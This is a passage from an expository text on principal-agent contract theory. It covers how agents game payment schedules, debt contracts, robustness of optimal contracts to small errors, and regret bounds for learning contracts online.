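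Kirkegaard's modified first-order approach is easier but covers fewer problems. It applies under the spanning condition, which says that the distribution of results at every effort is a mixture of the same two distributions, with weight $p(a)$ on the better one. Every problem with two outcomes satisfies this condition. The principal measures effort by its cost and draws the lowest concave curve that lies on or above $p$. She can induce an effort between the two extremes only if $p$ touches the curve there, and for those efforts the zero-slope condition is enough. She then compares the best of them with the lowest and highest efforts, which she treats separately. In the two-outcome example above, $p$ touches the curve at 0 and from 1/2 upwards.

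In an example by Aloisio Araujo and Humberto Moreira, effort $e$ costs the agent $e^2$ and succeeds with probability $e^3$. As a function of the cost $a = e^2$, the probability of success is $a^{3/2}$, which has increasing returns throughout. It therefore touches the concave curve only at its ends, so the principal can induce only the lowest or the highest effort. Kirkegaard notes that Araujo and Moreira reached the same conclusion but needed a computer to solve 20 systems of nonlinear equations. His method also correctly solves Mirrlees's problem, once he treats positive and negative payments separately.

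Researchers in numerical optimisation have also worked on this problem. *Smoothing SQP methods for solving degenerate nonsmooth constrained optimization problems* (2014) presents an algorithm that reaches Mirrlees's true optimum. Bai and colleagues keep the zero-slope condition but apply it only on the side of the optimum where the agent does not jump. In Mirrlees's example, they require the payment to be at most 1 and the action to be at least 0.5. Within that region, the zero-slope curve matches the agent's actual choices. The principal must know roughly where the jump is to choose such a region.

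### What the extra constraint does to pay

Each distant effort $a_k$ that the principal has to deter adds a term to the payment formula. Let $r_k(y)$ be the likelihood ratio of output $y$ under $a_k$ to the same output under the intended effort, and let $\nu_k$ be the multiplier on the constraint against $a_k$. The formula becomes

$$\frac{1}{u'(w(y))}=\lambda+\mu\,s(y)+\sum_k \nu_k\,\big[1-r_k(y)\big].$$

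The new terms have the same form as those in the formula for a finite list of actions, so the repaired contract combines that formula with the first-order one.

Under the tough contract above, the agent was tempted to cut effort from 100 to about 12. The table compares the score with $1-r_k(y)$, the corresponding factor in the new term.

| Output | Score | Evidence against an effort of 12 |
|---|---|---|
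| 50 | −0.02 | −0.24 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 150 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 200 | 0.04 | 0.99 |

The score rises by the same amount at each step, but the new term rises mostly between 50 and 100. An output of 100 is already good evidence that the agent did not give up, and an output of 200 is only slightly better evidence. Deterring him from giving up therefore requires extra pay at ordinary outputs rather than very high ones. The pay schedule is no longer a straight line above the point where pay begins, and Azevedo and Wolff find a visible bend in their case with a reservation wage of −$1,000.

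The same term affects which performance measures the principal should use. An attendance record may show whether the agent worked at all without showing whether he worked slightly harder. The usual test of a measure's value covers only small changes in effort, so by that test the record has no value. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* provides a test that accounts for distant constraints.

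If MLRP holds, adding a constraint against giving up does not by itself make pay fall as output rises, just as with a finite list of actions. Adding a constraint against working too hard can make pay fall as output rises, as in the six-outcome example.

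## Extreme schedules and how agents game them

Most of the schedules so far had a floor under the agent's pay. Without one, the principal may have no optimal contract, as in the earlier case with normal output and log utility. Mirrlees found that she can sometimes get as close as she likes to the payoff she would have if she could observe the agent's effort. In the best-known case, the agent is risk-averse and his output follows a normal distribution centred on his effort. If the principal can punish him without limit, any contract she might offer can be improved.

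### Ever rarer and harsher penalties

No contract can satisfy the payment formula at very low outputs here, because the normal score, $s(y)=(y-a^*)/\sigma^2$, falls without limit as output gets worse.

To get close to the full-information payoff, the principal pays a flat amount unless output falls below some very low cut-off $z$. Below the cut-off, she imposes a penalty that reduces the agent's utility by $D$. A little more effort lowers the chance of the penalty at the rate $f(z\mid a^*)$, so he makes the intended effort if

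$$D\,f(z\mid a^*)=c'(a^*).$$

An agent who does make that effort still risks the penalty through bad luck, and this costs him $D\,F(z\mid a^*)$ in utility on average. The principal has to compensate him for it. In his lecture notes, Stole shows that this cost vanishes as the cut-off falls. Every output below the cut-off has a score of at least $|s(z)|$ in size, so extra effort reduces the total probability of those outputs at a proportional rate of at least $|s(z)|$. It follows that

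$$D\,F(z\mid a^*)\;\le\;\frac{c'(a^*)}{|s(z)|}.$$

The numerator is fixed, and the denominator grows without limit as the principal lowers the cut-off. But she can never reduce the cost to zero, because the agent would not work without a penalty.

In the normal case from the earlier sections, money is in thousands of dollars and the agent's alternative job pays 9. Output has a standard deviation of 50, and the intended effort of 100 has a marginal cost of 1/150. Without a floor on payments, the principal can also take the agent's savings of 50, and the agent's log utility falls without limit as his wealth approaches zero.

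Suppose the principal sets the cut-off at an output of 0, two standard deviations below the intended effort. The density there is about 0.00108, so the penalty must lower the agent's utility by $(1/150)/0.00108\approx 6.2$, which leaves him with about $200. Lowering the cut-off to −50 makes the penalty about 17 times rarer and 12 times harsher.

| Cut-off | Chance of penalty if he works | Utility lost when penalised | Average utility loss | Average payment |
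|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 44 | 6.2 | 0.140 | 42.6 |
| −50 | 1 in 740 | 75 | 0.102 | 41.0 |
| −100 | 1 in 32,000 | 2,490 | 0.079 | 39.1 |
| −200 | 1 in a billion | 55 million | 0.054 | 36.9 |
| Effort observed | none | none | 0 | 32.3 |

Lowering the cut-off reduces the principal's cost slowly. The earlier schedule, which never paid less than zero, cost the principal 37.2 on average. These two-level schedules cost less than that only once the cut-off is more than five and a half standard deviations below the intended effort. Long before the cut-off is that low, the penalties stop making sense as sums of money. With the cut-off at −50, the penalty would have to leave the agent with far less than a billionth of a cent.

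Holmström compares the normal distribution with a case in which the principal can reach the full-information payoff exactly. In that case, output is effort plus luck, and luck is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An output below the intended effort proves that the agent slacked, so the principal can threaten a severe penalty for such outputs, and an agent who works never suffers it. When luck is normally distributed, no output proves slacking, but a low enough output comes arbitrarily close to proof.

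The argument depends on the shape of the distribution at outputs nobody has ever observed. Under the nearly normal Student-t distribution from the earlier section, with ten degrees of freedom, the score returns towards zero in the far tail. The agent's average utility loss reaches its minimum of about 0.19 at a cut-off near −35, and a lower cut-off makes penalties rarer but costs the principal more. If she wrongly assumed normal output and set the cut-off at −100, she would penalise a hard-working agent about 40 times as often as she had planned.

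The principal also needs unlimited penalties. *Divide and Confer* (2025), which calls Mirrlees's result the "unpleasant theorem", studies a receiver who gathers information from senders and cannot pay them. In that setting, the receiver has to spread the punishment over a range of events, and the best solution falls well short of the full-information outcome. Holmström calls Mirrlees's example "extremely unrealistic" but thinks it reveals a flaw in the model. The penalty works so well because the agent can only shift the mean of a normal distribution.

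### Discarding output and adding to it

The optimal schedule in the six-outcome example depends on a similar assumption, that the agent picks one of four actions and the principal then sees exactly the outcome chance produced. Dütting and colleagues remark that a real salesperson would hide or cancel orders. The cost of that is easy to calculate.

The schedule pays 0.145 for a result of 4.9, 3.927 for 5, 2.036 for 5.1 and nothing for the other results. If the agent can throw away output before the principal sees it, he will turn every 5.1 or 5.2 into a 5. Action 3 then brings him 2.51 on average, for a utility of 0.51. Action 4 always produces at least 5, so it brings him 3.927 for certain and a utility of 1.73. Actions 1 and 2 still give him only 0.036.

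He therefore takes action 4 and always reports 5. The principal keeps $5-3.927=1.073$ instead of 2.951. She would have earned 2.0125 by paying him nothing. Very little of her loss comes from the discarded output. She receives slightly more output than under action 3 (5 instead of 4.9875), but her average payment nearly doubles.

Now suppose he can secretly add his own money to the result, for example by placing an order himself. Consider the contract that induces action 4 by paying 8.8 for a result of 5.2 and nothing otherwise. Topping up a result of $x$ costs him $5.2-x$, which is at most 4.2, so he always does it. His expected utility from action $i$ is

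$$8.8-(5.2-R_i)-c_i \;=\; 3.6+(R_i-c_i).$$

The agent picks action 3, which has the highest welfare, and never has to add more than 0.3. The principal receives 5.2, pays 8.8 and loses 3.6 every time, as if she had given him the project plus 3.6.

| Contract | What the agent can do | His best response | Principal's payoff as planned | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal schedule | discard output | action 4, always reports 5 | 2.95 | 1.07 |
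| Optimal schedule | add money | action 2, tops up to 5 | 2.95 | 1.07 |
| 8.8 for a result of 5.2 | add money | action 3, tops up to 5.2 | 2.89 | −3.60 |
| 2.2 for a result of 5 or more | add money | action 1, tops up 4.9 to 5 | 2.89 | 1.49 |

The contract in the last row is monotone, so an agent who can only discard output can't exploit it. But an agent who can top up output can, because turning a 4.9 into a 5 costs him 0.1 and earns him a bonus of 2.2. If he takes action 1, which costs him nothing, he gets a 4.9 a quarter of the time and tops it up. His expected utility is then 0.525, compared with zero from action 4.

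Adding money is harder in practice than discarding output. *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers* (Palomino and Prat, 2002) assumes that a fund manager can reduce the reported return but not raise it. He can always waste money on unnecessary expenses or sell assets below market value, but a transfer from his own pocket into the fund would be easy to detect, and he may not have the money.

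### Innes's two requirements and the debt contract

A principal who expects these manipulations can account for them in the contract. If the agent can discard output, then a result of $x$ lets him collect the highest payment offered for $x$ or any lower result. She may as well promise him that amount directly, which gives a schedule that never falls as results improve. He then chooses the same action and gets the same pay without discarding any output.

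If he can add money, his effective pay for $x$ is the most he can get by topping up to some better result, after subtracting what the top-up costs. Offering him that directly gives a schedule that never rises by more than the result does. Together, the two requirements are

$$0\;\le\;t(x'')-t(x')\;\le\;x''-x' \qquad\text{whenever } x'<x''.$$

The left-hand inequality keeps the agent's pay from falling as the result improves, and the right-hand inequality does the same for the principal's share. Robert Innes imposed both in 1990. Poblete and Spulber explain that the right-hand inequality also guards against sabotage by the principal. If she kept less of a better result, she might sabotage the project once the agent had done the work.

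Innes showed that under MLRP, with a risk-neutral agent and limited liability, the best contract that meets both requirements is a debt contract. The principal takes everything up to a fixed sum, and the agent keeps the rest. The proof compares any other permitted contract with a debt contract that costs the same on average at the agent's current effort. The debt contract pays the agent nothing until results exceed the fixed sum, then rises as steeply as the rules allow, so it pays less for low results and more for high ones. Under MLRP, this makes lower effort less attractive to the agent and higher effort more attractive. If he works harder, the principal gains, because her share never falls as results improve.

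Suppose Innes's principal did not have to meet these requirements, but neither party could pay out more than the project earned. Her best contract would then give the agent nothing below a threshold and the entire result at or above it. With a threshold of 5, the principal would keep all of a 4.9 and none of a 5. The agent would therefore gain by adding 0.1 to a result of 4.9, and the principal would gain by destroying 0.1 of a result of 5. The agent's pay under this contract never falls as the result improves, so it is the requirement on the principal's share that makes debt the best contract instead.

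Poblete and Spulber explain when debt is the right form without relying on MLRP. They treat output $\Pi(\theta,a)$ as a function of luck $\theta$ and effort $a$, and ask where the principal should let pay rise. A steeper schedule at one level of luck rewards effort there, but it also raises the payment at every better level. They measure the return to steepness by a critical ratio,

$$\frac{g(\theta)}{1-G(\theta)}\cdot\frac{\Pi_a}{\Pi_\theta},$$

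where $g$ and $G$ are the density and distribution function of luck, and $\Pi_a$ and $\Pi_\theta$ are the increases in output from a little more effort and a little more luck. If the ratio rises with luck, pay should be flat at first and then rise one for one, which is debt. If it falls, the agent should keep everything up to a cap, as he would under a capped bonus. This can happen when effort matters most in bad times. If the ratio is constant, a linear contract is optimal, but so are many others.

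We can apply it to the repairman from the earlier section. The time until the machine breaks down is his effort multiplied by exponentially distributed luck, so the first factor is constant, the second is $\theta/a$, and the ratio rises. If he were risk-neutral, he should get a debt contract.

Agents can also get around a schedule by combining their output. Suppose two salespeople are each paid whatever they sell above 5, and they sell 4 and 6. Separately, they receive 0 and 1. If they book all the orders under one name, that person is credited with 10 and receives 5, which they can share. Stole notes that when many agents can trade output like this, only a linear schedule is immune.

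An agent who knows more than the principal about his costs or prospects can also game a menu of contracts. For any given effort, he will choose the contract that pays him most, which is also the one that costs her most. *Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard* (Gottlieb and Moreira, 2022) gives conditions, including the spanning condition, under which she should offer everyone a single contract. If MLRP also holds and her share cannot fall as results improve, that contract is debt.

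### Agents who watch their progress

An agent can't gain from a debt contract by discarding or adding output, but he can gain by adjusting his effort as results come in. Any threshold creates this opportunity. For example, suppose working costs a salesperson 1 a week and brings a sale half the time, and without work he sells nothing.

If the agent gets a bonus of 2 for making at least one sale in two weeks, he works in the first week and stops if he succeeds. If the bonus is instead 6 for making two sales, he stops after the first week if he fails. Under either bonus, on average, he works 1.5 weeks, makes 0.75 sales and is paid 1.5. A commission of 2 per sale keeps him working in both weeks, so the principal gets one sale on average and still pays 2 per sale.

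In Holmström's example, a salesperson who has already reached the monthly target, or is far below it near the end of the month, may delay sales to get a head start on the next month. A commission pays the same for one more sale regardless of what has happened so far.

*Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1987) proves this idea in a formal model. In each period, the agent sells one unit or none, and he chooses his effort after seeing everything that has happened so far. The principal pays him at the end and may use the whole history of sales. The optimal contract gives him the same base pay and the same bonus per sale in every period, so his total pay is linear in total sales. His pay does not depend on when the sales occur, because the principal wants the same effort throughout.

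In the continuous version, the agent controls the rate at which output drifts upwards while random shocks push it up and down. Under the optimal contract he chooses a constant rate, so final output is normally distributed around his effort, as in Mirrlees's problem. If he had to fix his effort at the start, rare, harsh penalties would again come close to the full-information payoff. But he can see his progress, so under such a scheme he would relax whenever he was safely above the cut-off.

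Linear pay is optimal only under particular assumptions. Edmans and Gabaix's *A Primer on Tractable Incentive Contracts* lists them: exponential utility, an effort cost measured in money, normally distributed noise and continuous time. Exponential utility means constant absolute risk aversion, so early success does not change how the agent feels about later risks. With log utility, the wealth he gained in a good first half of the year would change how he responded to the same commission.

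The best commission rate then follows from a short calculation. Let the agent receive $\alpha y+\beta$, let $r$ be his risk aversion and let $c(e)$ be the cost of effort $e$. The money value of the contract to him is

$$\alpha e+\beta-c(e)-\tfrac12 r\alpha^2\sigma^2,$$

where the last term is the cost of bearing risk. He works until $c'(e)=\alpha$. The base pay $\beta$ only divides the total gain, so the principal chooses $\alpha$ to maximise $e-c(e)-\tfrac12 r\alpha^2\sigma^2$, which gives

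$$\alpha^*=\frac{1}{1+r\sigma^2c''}.$$

With a standard deviation of 50, a cost of $e^2/200$ and risk aversion of 0.02, all with money in thousands of dollars, the commission is $1/(1+0.5)$, or two-thirds, and the agent's effort is about 67. Doubling the standard deviation lowers the commission to one-third, because it quadruples the variance of the agent's pay at any given rate.

Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute their result favoring linear pay partly to the agent's wide range of strategies. Other arguments for linear pay rest on worst-case guarantees and assume the agent has more options than the principal knows about.

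### Agents who gamble

An agent may also be able to change the spread of his results without changing their average. Suppose he keeps everything above 5 under a debt contract and expects a result of exactly 5, which would pay him nothing. If he can replace it with a coin toss between 4 and 6, he gets 0.5 on average, and a coin toss between 0 and 10 would get him 2.5. The average result is still 5, so the principal loses on average what the agent gains.

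In *Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent*, Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2020) study an agent who can add any such gamble at no cost. To deter gambling, the principal has to make the agent's utility concave in output. In the simplest case, the agent is risk-neutral and has limited liability. The principal would like to concentrate his pay on the best results, as in a debt contract, but this would make his utility convex. The closest she can come is a linear contract, which is therefore optimal.

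To keep a risk-averse agent from gambling, a contract must make his utility concave in output, but his pay need not be concave. The repairman has no reason to gamble because his utility is linear even though his pay steepens. The agent with log utility and normally distributed output does have a reason, because his pay starts to rise only at an output of 50. If he expects exactly that output, a coin toss between outputs of 0 and 100 is worth about $15,000 to him.

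Gambling also defeats the optimal schedule in the six-outcome example. Suppose the agent can exchange any result for a gamble between other results with the same average. A result of 4.9 earns him only 0.145, but he can exchange it for a gamble that yields 5 with probability 0.975 and 1 otherwise, which earns him 3.83 on average. He can do the same with a result of 1.1, at less favourable odds. Any result between 1 and 5 is then worth 54/55 of its excess over 1 to him. His best choice is now action 2, which has an expected result of 3.5 and earns him an average of $2.5\times 54/55\approx 2.45$, leaving the principal about 1.05.

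Free and unlimited gambles are an extreme assumption. In Palomino and Prat's model, a fund manager chooses both his effort and the riskiness of the portfolio, and taking more or less than the efficient level of risk reduces the expected return. Palomino and Prat agree that a debt contract would encourage too much risk, but under their conditions the best contract pays a fixed bonus for any return above a threshold.

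A higher threshold leads the manager to take more risk, but the principal may still want one because it makes the bonus relatively harder to earn without effort. When departing from efficient risk is costly, she sets a high threshold and the manager takes too much risk. When adjusting risk costs little, she sets a low threshold and he takes too little. A bonus would not work in the setting of Barron and colleagues, because a manager just below the threshold could gamble for it at no cost.

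Palomino and Prat also describe an earlier model by Sudipto Bhattacharya and Paul Pfleiderer in which a fund manager's optimal pay rises with the return up to the average and then falls. The investor in that model doesn't know the manager's forecasting ability but can verify how much risk he takes. After an excellent year, a manager who could reduce the reported return would report an average one to avoid the lower pay.

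### Evidence from sales, funds, banks and schools

Economists have found several of these manipulations in practice. *Risk-Taking & Optimal Contracts*, by Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, cites studies by Oyer (1998) and Larkin (2014) of salespeople who speed up or delay sales to meet their quotas. Oyer looked for the effect in seasonal patterns of business around the end of the fiscal year. The paper also cites a 1997 study by Chevalier and Ellison of portfolio managers who adjust the riskiness of their investments, and other studies of executives who cut maintenance to meet earnings targets.

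Executives' bonuses offer many opportunities for gaming. Holmström notes that they are often linear over a range of performance, with a cap and a lower cut-off, whereas salespeople and estate agents usually earn uncapped commissions. Poblete and Spulber report that the economist Michael Jensen recommended linear bonuses for executives, without targets or caps.

The most notorious cases involve falsified results, which changing the shape of the schedule would not have prevented. Branch managers at the American bank Wells Fargo had strong incentives to sell more products to existing customers, and the bank measured their performance daily. As the bank tightened its sales goals, some managers opened accounts without customers' knowledge. According to Holmström, the accounts brought the bank only about $2.6 million in profit and cost customers an estimated $2.50 each. Thousands of employees lost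 their jobs or resigned. The bank paid $185 million in penalties, and the damage to its reputation cost it far more.

An investigation of the 2009 competency test in Atlanta's public schools found cheating at 44 of 56 schools. It found that 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers, and 11 teachers were later convicted of racketeering. Holmström links the scandal to the introduction of test-based incentives. The Atlanta case has no comparison group to show how much cheating a different pay scheme would have produced, and those involved also described intense pressure to perform.

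A commission on every new account would have rewarded false accounts just as a sales target did. Holmström's answer to this problem is to weaken the incentive. In his model, measured output is the sum of real work $e_1$ and manipulation $e_2$, but the principal values only the real work. Suppose real work costs the agent $e_1^2/2$ and manipulation costs him $ke_2^2/2$, where a higher $k$ means that manipulation is harder. At a commission rate of $\alpha$, he chooses $e_1=\alpha$ and $e_2=\alpha/k$. The total gain is

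$$\alpha-\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^2}{2k},$$

which is highest at $\alpha=k/(k+1)$. If manipulation is as easy as real work, the best rate is one-half. If it is three times as hard, the best rate is three-quarters. These rates are below one even though there is no luck in the model, so the agent bears no risk.

Strong incentives can still work when the employer controls the side effects. Holmström mentions Safelite, which replaces car windshields, and Lincoln Electric, which makes welding equipment. Both introduced aggressive piece rates successfully, but had to change other parts of their organisations to avoid manipulation and neglect of unmeasured work.

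## Testing how a contract responds to small errors

A payment schedule can fail even if the agent never manipulates a result. The principal calculates it from estimates of the agent's costs and of how likely each result is under each action, and those estimates will be slightly wrong. Under an exactly optimal contract, the agent is usually indifferent between the intended action and another one, so even a small error can lead him to switch.

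### Why the cheapest contract leaves the agent indifferent

If a contract makes the agent strictly prefer the intended action to every alternative, the principal can cut all the payments by a tiny percentage without changing his choice. So the cheapest contract, if it pays anything, must leave him indifferent between the intended action and at least one alternative.

A corner schedule with $k$ positive payments makes at least $k$ incentive constraints bind, by the same corner argument that limits the number of positive payments. Each binding constraint leaves the agent indifferent between the intended action and an alternative. The optimal schedule in the six-outcome example has three positive payments, so the agent is indifferent between all four actions.

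When the agent switches between two actions he likes equally, he loses nothing, but the principal can lose a lot. Her payoff is the welfare of his action minus his utility. His utility changes continuously with the payments, because it is the highest of several quantities that each change continuously, but the welfare jumps when he switches. In the two-outcome case at the start, a bonus $b$ below 4/3 leaves the principal with 1, and a bonus of 4/3 or more leaves her with $3-b$. At $b=4/3$ her payoff jumps by 2/3, which is the welfare that the agent's work creates.

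The size of the loss therefore depends little on the size of the mistake. Underpaying by a cent costs the principal as much as underpaying by ten cents if either is enough to make the agent switch actions.

### Errors in costs, probabilities and payments

Suppose the principal offers the optimal schedule in the six-outcome example. If the three costly actions each cost the agent more than the principal thought, by however little, he takes the free action. Her payoff drops from 2.951 to 1.976, so she would have done better to pay nothing and keep 2.0125.

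| What the principal got wrong | Agent's action | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 2.951 |
| All three positive costs are slightly higher | 1 | 1.976 |
| All three positive costs are 1 per cent lower | 4 | 2.851 |
| Only action 2 costs slightly less | 2 | 2.464 |
| Only action 3 costs slightly less | 3 | 2.951 |

Even rounding can change the agent's choice. If the principal rounds the payments for 4.9, 5 and 5.1 to three decimals, she pays 0.145, 3.927 and 2.036. The agent then gets 0.03625 from action 1 and 0.036 from action 3, so he takes action 1. If she rounds to two decimals, she pays 0.15, 3.93 and 2.04, and by luck he takes action 3, which leaves her with 2.9475.

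Monotone contracts can be just as fragile. The contract that pays 8.8 for a result of 5.2 and nothing otherwise induces action 4 and should leave the principal with 2.8875. If the true probability of a 5.2 under action 4 is 0.24 instead of 0.25, the agent's expected pay is 2.112, which is less than his cost of 2.2. He takes action 1 instead, and the principal gets 2.0125.

A principal who estimated that probability from 1,000 past results would typically be off by about 1.4 percentage points. If she then set the prize at exactly 2.2 divided by her estimate, the agent would refuse to work whenever the estimate was too high, which would happen about half the time.

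The prize is sensitive to this error because it is so large that each percentage point of probability is worth 0.088 to the agent. The flat bonus of 2.2 for any result of 5 or more costs the same on average, but it still works if some of the 5.2s turn out to be 5.1s. It fails only if the agent's cost is higher than expected or if action 4 sometimes produces less than 5. To guard against a one-point error in the probability of payment, the principal would have to raise the top prize to about 9.17, which adds 0.09 to the average payment. Raising the flat bonus to 2.22 gives the same protection and adds 0.02.

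### Giving the agent a small share of the result

Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025) propose a more general repair in *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*. They assume that the agent may take any action whose utility to him is less than $\delta$ below the highest he can get, and they judge a contract by the action in this set that is worst for the principal. He might take such an action because he misread the contract or failed to work out his best choice, or because the principal misjudged his costs. If her estimate of his utility from each action is off by less than 0.005, for example, then the action that is truly best for him is less than 0.01 below the highest utility she calculates.

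The repair is to mix a small share $\beta$ of the result into the payments. If the original contract pays $t_j$ for a result worth $x_j$, the new one pays

$$t'_j=(1-\beta)\,t_j+\beta\,x_j .$$

Let $U_i$ and $V_i$ be the agent's utility and the principal's payoff from action $i$ under the original contract. Under the new contract, the agent gets $U_i+\beta V_i$ and the principal gets $(1-\beta)V_i$. The agent now has a small stake in the principal's payoff, so an action that is bad for her is also slightly bad for him.

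Suppose the original contract was meant to induce action $i$, and under the new one the agent takes some action $k$ that is within $\delta$ of his best. Then

$$U_k+\beta V_k\;\ge\;U_i+\beta V_i-\delta .$$

Action $i$ was his best choice under the original contract, so $U_i\ge U_k$, and therefore $V_k\ge V_i-\delta/\beta$. If the original contract was optimal, $V_i$ is the highest payoff the principal could get from an agent who never errs. Calling this payoff OPT, she now gets at least

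$$(1-\beta)\left(\text{OPT}-\frac{\delta}{\beta}\right).$$

A larger share gives the agent a stronger reason to avoid actions that hurt the principal, but it also costs the principal more. The guarantee is highest at $\beta=\sqrt{\delta/\text{OPT}}$, where it equals $(\sqrt{\text{OPT}}-\sqrt{\delta})^2$. Bacchiocchi and colleagues scale the rewards so that none exceeds 1 and set $\beta=\sqrt\delta$, which gives their bound of $\text{OPT}-2\sqrt\delta+\delta$. They credit the idea of moving payments towards the principal's rewards to a 2021 paper by Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen.

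In the six-outcome example with $\delta=0.01$, the best share is about 0.058 and the guarantee is about 2.62. The agent's new stake is large enough to rule out actions 1 and 2 but not action 4, so in the worst case he takes action 4 and the principal keeps 2.685, slightly more than the guarantee.

She can do better still by solving the linear program for action 3 again, this time requiring that action to beat every alternative by 0.01. Her average payment then rises by only 0.021, which is 0.01 times the sum of the three multipliers used to prove the original schedule optimal.

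| Contract | 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.2 | Payoff if the agent never errs | Worst payoff if he errs by less than 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.145 | 3.927 | 2.036 | 0 | 2.951 | 1.976 |
| With a 5.8 per cent share | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.422 | 3.990 | 2.215 | 0.303 | 2.779 | 2.685 |
| With a margin of 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.189 | 3.905 | 2.087 | 0 | 2.930 | 2.930 |

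Both repaired contracts still pay less for 5.1 than for 5, and even less for 5.2. The non-monotone shape and the fragility are therefore separate problems, and here the principal can fix the fragility for less than one per cent of her payoff. But the margin of 0.01 is small enough to disappear if action 3 produces a 5 about a quarter of a percentage point less often than she thought, and an unpaid result that much more often.

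The margin is cheap here because the four actions are quite different from one another. It can be much more expensive when the agent has many similar actions. Suppose all his actions are free, each gives a different probability of a result worth 1, and these probabilities run from 0 to 1. If he never errs, the principal can pay nothing and rely on the tie-breaking convention to get 1. If he can err by $\delta$, she has to pay a share $\alpha$ of the result, and he may still choose a success probability as low as about $1-\delta/\alpha$. She gets

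$$(1-\alpha)\left(1-\frac{\delta}{\alpha}\right),$$

which is at most $1-2\sqrt\delta+\delta$. With $\delta=0.01$, she loses 19 per cent of her payoff. Bacchiocchi and colleagues use a finite version of this case to show that no better general bound is possible.

They also prove that the best payoff the principal can guarantee herself falls continuously as $\delta$ rises from zero. So although a tiny error can ruin a particular contract, it can only slightly reduce the payoff she can guarantee by planning for it.

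Finding the contract with the best guarantee takes more work than finding the ordinary optimum, but it is still practical. The principal considers each pair of actions, supposing that the first is the agent's best choice and the second is the worst for her among those he might take. Every other action must then be either at least $\delta$ worse for him than the first or no worse for her than the second. Bacchiocchi and colleagues show that, with $n$ actions, $n+1$ linear programs for each pair cover all the ways to meet this requirement. The six-outcome example needs at most 80 programs. Other kinds of uncertainty can be harder to handle. They cite a result by Bernasconi and colleagues that if the principal knows only a set of possible costs, even approximating the contract with the best worst case can be computationally hard.

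### Learning a contract from experience

A principal who does not know the costs and probabilities could try different contracts on a series of agents and watch the results. Researchers measure her performance by regret, the total amount she loses over $T$ rounds compared with using the best single contract throughout. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, her average loss per round approaches zero.

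In *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design*, Zhu, Bates and colleagues (2022) gave the first regret bound for contracts with arbitrary payments between 0 and 1. With $m$ possible outcomes, their algorithm has regret of order $T^{1-1/(2m+1)}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also stated that no algorithm could do better than $T^{1-1/(m+2)}$. For linear contracts, they showed that the best achievable rate is $T^{2/3}$, however many outcomes there are.

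Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts*, have since found that the exact rate for general contracts is $T^{m/(m+1)}$ up to logarithmic factors, which is better than Zhu and colleagues had said was possible. Ai and colleagues trace the discrepancy to the earlier proof, which used one more outcome than the stated result allowed. With more than two outcomes, that proof also had a deeper flaw. It lowered the cost of one action and checked each outcome separately to see whether the agent would choose that action, even though his losses add up across outcomes and he receives the cost reduction only once.

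The two rates imply very different learning times. Suppose the principal wants her average loss to be a tenth of the largest possible reward. Leaving out constants and logarithms, she needs about a thousand rounds to learn a linear contract and about ten million to learn a general contract with six outcomes. For a loss of one hundredth, she needs about a million rounds for the linear contract and a hundred trillion for the general one.

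Testing a grid of contracts and keeping the best can fail because the grid point nearest to the optimum may be on the wrong side of a jump. With a linear contract, the principal can avoid this by rounding the share up. A higher share never leads the agent to choose an action with a lower expected result, so the principal loses only the extra share. In the two-outcome case, a share of 0.68 instead of 2/3 costs her 0.04, while a share of 0.66 would make the agent coast.

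In their 2026 introduction, Dütting and colleagues call this a "safe" direction. General contracts also have a safe direction, but it is much narrower. Zhu and colleagues found that the principal's payoff cannot fall much if she moves a short way from any contract towards the rewards themselves, or within a narrow cone around that direction. Mixing in a share of the result is such a move. But she does not know where the best contract is, so she has to cover the whole space of contracts with these cones, and the number she needs grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

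Only the $m-1$ differences between payments matter for incentives. Ai and colleagues avoid the jumps by adding the probability of the corresponding outcome to each difference and putting these sums on the grid. Two contracts on opposite sides of a jump have similar payments but very different probabilities, so their sums are far apart. If all the sums for two contracts are close, their payments and probabilities must both be close, and so must the principal's payoffs.

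To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best contract with $m$ outcomes, the principal needs about $\varepsilon^{-(m-1)}$ grid points and about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ trials at each, or about $\varepsilon^{-(m+1)}$ rounds in total. A linear contract has only one number to learn, so it needs about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rounds, the same as a general contract with two outcomes.

Ai and colleagues conclude that finer performance categories may allow a better contract but also make it harder to learn. In the six-outcome example, the principal only needs to know whether the result was at least 5 to pay the flat bonus of 2.2. This contract earns her 0.064 less than the exact optimum, which requires her to distinguish between results of 4.9, 5 and 5.1.

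These rates describe the hardest cases, and the principal can often do better if she knows more about the problem. In the hard cases that Zhu and colleagues built, the number of actions available to the agent grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. Ai and colleagues cite an algorithm by Bacchiocchi and others that needs only a polynomial number of rounds when the number of actions is fixed. They also cite a result by Chen and others that a polynomial number of rounds is enough if more effort always shifts results upwards and has diminishing returns. The six-outcome example has only four actions, but it violates the second condition.

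*Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (2026) simplifies the agent instead. He has two actions, and the principal knows everything about him except his cost per unit of effort. Any contract then separates agents who find high effort worthwhile from those who do not, so choosing a contract amounts to choosing a cost threshold.

Requiring pay to rise with results may not help as much. Ho, Slivkins and Vaughan earlier searched only a finite set of monotone contracts, which may exclude the optimum. Cohen and others also required that pay never rise faster than the value of the result. These two requirements, which also stop an agent from gaining by discarding or adding output, let them limit the error from using a grid, but the number of rounds in their bound still grew exponentially with the number of outcomes. Dütting and colleagues list as an open problem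 whether a condition such as MLRP is enough to avoid exponential growth.

### When the two parties disagree about the odds

The principal also needs to know what the agent believes, because the agent chooses his action using his own estimates of the probabilities. In the earlier case with square-root utility, a high result gave the agent two more units of utility than a low one, and working raised the chance of a high result from 1/4 to 3/4. If the agent thinks working raises it only to 0.74, he expects to gain 0.98 units of utility from working and lose 1 unit from the effort, so he will not work, even though the principal's estimates are right.

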